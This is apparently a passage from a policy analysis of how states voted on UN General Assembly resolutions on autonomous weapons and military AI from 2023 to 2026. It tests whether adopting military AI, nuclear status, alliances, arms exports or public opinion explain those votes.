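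Both organisations campaign for a treaty, and a large majority helps their case. This matters because coding states' positions requires judgement. In 2019, for example, the Non-Aligned Movement called for a binding instrument on behalf of 125 states, including India, Belarus and North Korea. A coder who took group statements at face value would have to list all three as supporters. The campaigners evidently didn't do that, but anyone using their count has to trust many smaller decisions of this kind.

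The count is also a poor measure of change. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research listed 130 states as supporters, meaning they had expressed support at some point since its monitoring began. A government that had since lost interest would presumably still be on the list.

*Because We Take Our Values to War*, by the legal scholar de Silva de Alwis, examines governments' replies to a February 2024 UN request for all states' views on autonomous weapons. She and a research assistant coded the replies by category. Separate categories are useful because a government can be strict about human control and still reject a treaty. But governments chose whether to reply, and one year's replies cannot show whether any of them changed position. De Silva de Alwis also takes a position herself, that autonomous weapons should have to be free of algorithmic bias as well as comply with the laws of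 war.

Recorded votes cover nearly every state each year, and nobody has to interpret a state's statements to classify its position. For the 12 opponents, the votes differ from the coded positions. In the General Assembly vote of December 2025, only five of the 12 voted no, and Poland abstained. The other six, including Britain and Japan, neither voted no nor abstained. Both the votes and the coding can be right, because a government can support further talks while opposing a binding result.

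### Who counts as a user

Researchers can measure a state's use of AI by its weapons, its spending or reports of combat, and each measure gives a different list of users. An inventory of weapons is the most reliable measure, but the result depends on which weapons are counted. At least 89 states are users if automated air defence is included, but far fewer are if the count is limited to weapons that search for their own targets.

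Spending on AI is better evidence of what a government wants than of what it has, because a research budget may never produce a weapon. Few defence ministries publish a separate figure for AI.

Combat reports are the closest measure of real use, but they favour wars that journalists can reach, and they often use the term "autonomous weapons" loosely. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. The list shows where the weapons are used but not who uses them, and most drones in those wars have a human pilot.

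Campaigners' evidence on adoption has a more serious problem. *The Political Landscape* describes weapons programmes in India, Israel, Russia and the United States, all of which it lists as opponents of a treaty. It includes Pakistan, Turkey and China in its survey of support for regulation but does not mention their drones. Anyone who used this guide to code adoption would find that every user opposes a treaty, simply because the guide covers weapons programmes only in countries that oppose one.

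A list made for another purpose avoids this. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American public opinion, names the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Singapore and South Korea as the forerunners in military autonomy. But it gives them as examples, so the list is short and leaves out Turkey and Ukraine.

### Four years of votes

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee (the First Committee) and then in plenary, where all members vote again. The table uses the plenary vote for the two middle years.

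| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, Ukraine |
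| Plenary, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states that Løvold does not name |

The 2024 names come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the 2025 names from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Løvold names the five opponents in 2026.

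Small changes in the number of votes in favour mean little, because they depend on which states are present. From 2023 to 2024, the plenary total rose from 152 to 166, while the committee total fell from 164 to 161. In 2025 the committee recorded 156 votes in favour, and the plenary recorded 164 a few weeks later.

Changes in individual states' votes are more informative. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no from 2025. India moved from no to abstention to yes. Israel moved from abstention to no in 2025, the same year as the US change, and North Korea made the same move in 2024. Argentina went from yes to abstention in 2025. Burundi, which has no known military AI to protect, went from yes to no in 2025 but did not vote no in October 2026.

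Mali and Niger voted no in 2023 and yes in 2024, and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to voting yes. Nine states abstained in 2024 but not in 2023: India, the three Baltic states, Fiji, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Of these, only Nicaragua and Poland abstained again in 2025. Syria, which had abstained twice, did not abstain that year.

The sponsors changed the text each year, which makes the switches harder to interpret. The 2023 resolution stressed an urgent need to address the problem, and the 2024 one set up consultations in New York open to all states. The 2025 text dropped any requirement for more consultations and asked the parties to the CCW to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots calls this a "modest approach" and regrets that the text did not ask for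 negotiations to start. The 2026 text asked for those negotiations to start.

### How India and the United States voted on the details

In 2025 the committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the resolution. India and the United States supported almost the same number of them, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, but took opposite sides on the resolution as a whole.

| State | Paragraphs supported | Abstained | Opposed | Resolution as a whole |
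|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 8 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| United States | 7 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Israel | 1 | 8 | 2 | No |
| Russia | 0 | 6 | 5 | No |
| China | 0 | 11 | 0 | Abstained |
| Turkey | 0 | 11 | 0 | Abstained |

India abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, so its yes vote was not a vote for a treaty. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. The sponsors had just removed the requirement for talks in New York, outside the CCW. India therefore probably switched its vote more because of the change in the text than because of anything that changed in India.

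The United States voted against future negotiations and against a paragraph that only put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the following year. The agenda paragraph could not have restricted any weapon, so the vote against it looks more like resistance to the Assembly's involvement than protection of American systems. The United States still supported seven paragraphs, whereas Russia supported none. Coding both countries as opponents hides that difference.

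### The vote on nuclear command

In December 2025 the General Assembly also held its first vote on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. By 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted no, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

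Three of the opponents, Britain, France and the United States, had already promised much the same thing in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution, and China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control such decisions.

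A wish to protect their own use of AI does not explain the three votes well. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, which urged all states to support the resolution, acknowledged that the text did not necessarily rule out putting AI into these systems. The three governments may have objected to the resolution's scope, which covered communications as well as launch decisions, or to its description of human control as a requirement "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". They may also have preferred a promise they had written themselves to a demand from states without nuclear weapons. The United States reportedly did something similar in Geneva, where it helped to delete requirements that its own weapons policy contains.

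Britain and France are both developing military AI, but neither opposed that year's resolutions on autonomous weapons or on military AI in general. They voted no only on this resolution, which concerned nuclear weapons that they have and nearly every other state lacks. This fits the idea that states resist rules on what they own, but what mattered here was owning nuclear weapons, not AI.

### Users and non-users in one table

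The vote on the paragraph about future negotiations is the best measure of support in 2025, because it was on one fairly clear question. The committee approved the paragraph by 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions. The adopters in the table are the twelve military users compared earlier on the REAIM declarations, plus Singapore from the list of forerunners. Ukraine, one of the original twelve, did not vote on this paragraph, so the total is still twelve.

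| | Voted for | Voted against or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4: Britain, France, Pakistan, Singapore | 8: China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, United States |
| Other states | 131 | 10: Argentina, Belarus, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, North Korea, Paraguay, Romania, Saudi Arabia |

Two-thirds of the adopters withheld support, compared with 7% of the other states. Part of this gap comes from which states were counted as adopters. These states get attention because they are powerful or have resisted a treaty, while less prominent countries with similar weapons count as non-adopters. The next table shows the results when doubtful cases are reclassified.

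| Change to the table | Adopters withholding support | Other states withholding support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 12 (67%) | 10 of 141 (7%) |
| Count only the six forerunners as adopters | 5 of 6 (83%) | 13 of 147 (9%) |
| Move India, Iran and Pakistan to non-adopters | 6 of 9 (67%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
| Move Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden to adopters | 9 of 17 (53%) | 9 of 136 (7%) |
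| Count abstention as support | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 of 141 (1%) |
| Count all 89 states with automated air defence | At most 18 of 89 (20%) | Not known |

India, Iran and Pakistan are doubtful cases because an operator controls their best-known drones or sets the target before launch. The five states in the fourth row have advanced arms industries and automated defences on ships or on land. The last row is an upper limit, since only 18 states voted no or abstained. Even if all 18 have such defences, the other 71 operators voted yes or did not vote.

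Adopters are therefore less supportive under every definition that can be checked, but the gap is much smaller under the widest one. This could be because governments worry about new weapons and assume that a treaty will exempt old ones. It could also be because the narrow definitions mostly cover powerful states, whose size and rivalries would make them wary of a treaty anyway.

Following the same states over time gives a different result. Military AI spread between 2023 and 2025, so if use softens positions, the adopters should have moved towards no. Two did, the United States and Israel, while India moved towards yes. The rest ended where they started, apart from Ukraine, whose abstention in 2024 is hard to interpret because it didn't take part in any of the paragraph votes a year later. That doesn't rule out an effect of use, since three years is short and the text kept changing. But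 the gap between adopters and other states already existed when the votes began, and the votes give no evidence that growing use created it.

### Other explanations for the same votes

If use of AI were the main cause of states' positions, it should predict those positions better than the alternative explanations do. The table applies several of these alternatives to the same paragraph.

| Group of states | Withheld support | Supporters in the group |
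|---|---|---|
| Military users of AI | 8 of 12 | Britain, France, Pakistan, Singapore |
| States with nuclear weapons | 6 of 9 | Britain, France, Pakistan |
| Permanent members of the Security Council | 3 of 5 | Britain, France |
| Ten largest arms exporters, 2020–24 | 5 of 10 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
| NATO and EU states near Russia | 3 of 7 | Estonia, Finland, Norway, Poland |
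| NATO members | 5 of 32 | The other 27 |

Nuclear weapons explain the positions as well as use of AI does, and the table cannot be used to separate the two because eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are also adopters. The four adopters without nuclear weapons are Iran, South Korea, Turkey and Singapore. Three of them withheld support, compared with 9 of the 140 non-nuclear states that are not adopters. Nuclear status therefore does not explain the whole gap, but four countries are weak evidence that AI explains the rest, especially as Iran and South Korea both have dangerous neighbours.

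#### Threat

States near Russia can face the same threat and still vote differently. In the committee's 2025 vote on the mine ban, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had all decided to leave the treaty, abstained, while Norway and Romania voted yes. On future negotiations about autonomous weapons, Estonia, Finland, Norway and Poland voted yes, while Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained. Threat clearly matters to some of these governments, but it doesn't determine their votes on both weapons. Finland, for example, decided to leave a ban that already restricted it but supported talks on a new one.

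#### Great-power status and alliances

Britain and France don't easily fit an explanation based on great-power status. The three strongest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, all withheld support, but Britain and France, the other two permanent members of the UN Security Council, did not. A narrower explanation, that only states hoping to lead in military technology resist limits, would fit better, but it would be nearly impossible to distinguish from one based on states' own use of AI.

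Being an American ally explains little about how states voted overall. Of the 31 other NATO members, 27 supported a paragraph that the United States opposed. Japan and South Korea abstained, but Australia and the Philippines, also American allies, voted yes. Political closeness to the current American government may explain more. Argentina is not a treaty ally but has courted President Trump, and it voted no.

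#### Arms industry

After the review conference in November 2026, the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia blamed the weak outcome on big arms-producing nations such as the United States and Russia. The votes only partly support this. Of the ten largest arms exporters in 2020–24, according to SIPRI's figures, the five in western Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Britain and Spain) voted yes, and the other five (the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea) did not. Turkey's requests in Geneva suggest that an arms industry may still affect what a government wants exempted, even if it doesn't determine whether that government supports negotiations.

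#### Change of government

The American switch followed a change of president, which may explain it, but most of the other important switches happened without a change of leader. India had the same prime minister when it voted no, when it abstained and when it voted yes. Israel's prime minister and Argentina's president were also the same before and after their countries switched.

### Would public opinion explain the differences?

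Governments might take different positions because their publics hold different views. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this more broadly than any earlier study. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses were lethal, and both the lethal and non-lethal uses varied in how much freedom the machine had to act.

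Of the six military uses of AI, people in every country least supported a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general benefits society. Each one-point rise in that belief went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for more hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but had almost no connection with support for the six uses overall.

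In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some respondents may find AI alarming and therefore want their own army to have it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't confirm this. If they are right, public fear of AI will not necessarily push governments towards limits.

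Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. States' positions in Geneva vary far more, from France's readiness to negotiate to US opposition, so differences in public attitudes are unlikely to explain them. Respondents in China and Taiwan were more accepting than Europeans, yet China's government says it wants a ban of some kind.

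The survey has important limits as evidence about governments. It covered only four of the twelve military users of AI compared earlier (Britain, China, France and the United States) and left out the other eight, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Respondents said whether they found uses of AI appropriate, not whether they wanted a treaty, and the fully autonomous example was a defensive system, which people may find easier to accept. The survey did not measure how politicians respond to public opinion, and an authoritarian government may not respond at all.

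In an experiment reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what they told respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target and about the enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons overall. Brazil's government wants a treaty quickly and the American government opposes one, even though the public in both countries responded similarly to information about risk. But the respondents were judging a hypothetical war, and the study did not cover officials.

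*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier American experiment, suggests how use could affect opinion. It gave 999 people a choice between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-backed operation against insurgents. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support rose quickly when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. An army that could show its autonomous weapons made fewer such errors might therefore win public support for weaker limits, while a bad accident could reduce that support.

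Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Løvold reports that a Future of Life Institute survey published in October 2026 found that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. That figure may overstate support, because most people will agree to "control" dangerous weapons and the institute campaigns for a treaty. If it is even roughly right, British ministers had ample public support for a firmer position than the one they took in November.

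### What comparison could isolate use of AI?

The United States, a leading user of AI, switched its vote from yes to no in 2025, but this single case can't show how much its use of AI mattered. At least four things changed between the 2024 and 2025 votes: a new president took office, the text began to mention future negotiations, the review conference came a year closer, and American forces adopted more AI. The timing doesn't favour adoption as the explanation either, because the Pentagon opened its AI platform to all staff in December 2025, after the committee had voted.

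Comparing the United States with Argentina, which has hardly any military AI, does not establish whether adoption changed the American position. If a yes counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1, the United States fell by 2 points between the plenary votes of 2024 and 2025, and Argentina fell by 1. If the United States would also have fallen by 1 without adopting AI, adoption might explain the other point. However, Argentina was probably following Washington, so it is not an independent comparison. The remaining point could also be due to the new administration, which only the United States had.

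A better comparison would use two states with stable governments, the same allies and the same threatening neighbour, where only one fields an autonomous weapon between two votes on identical wording. Latvia and Estonia come close to meeting every condition except the one about the weapon. Both abstained in 2024 and voted for the resolution as a whole in the committee in 2025, but they split over future negotiations. A researcher who knew when each country received its weapons could check whether the split followed the deliveries. The comparison would be stronger if one country had received the weapon later because of a factory delay rather than a government decision.

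The researcher should also compare votes on subjects that the weapon does not affect, such as landmines. A state that became more hostile to every kind of arms control after a delivery probably had a reason other than the weapon. One pair of states could still mislead, so the test would need a dozen or more pairs, and coders who did not know which states had received the weapons.

Identical wording is the hardest condition to meet because the resolution has called for something different every year. Its sponsors could meet it by keeping one paragraph unchanged, and any delegation could then request a separate vote on that paragraph.
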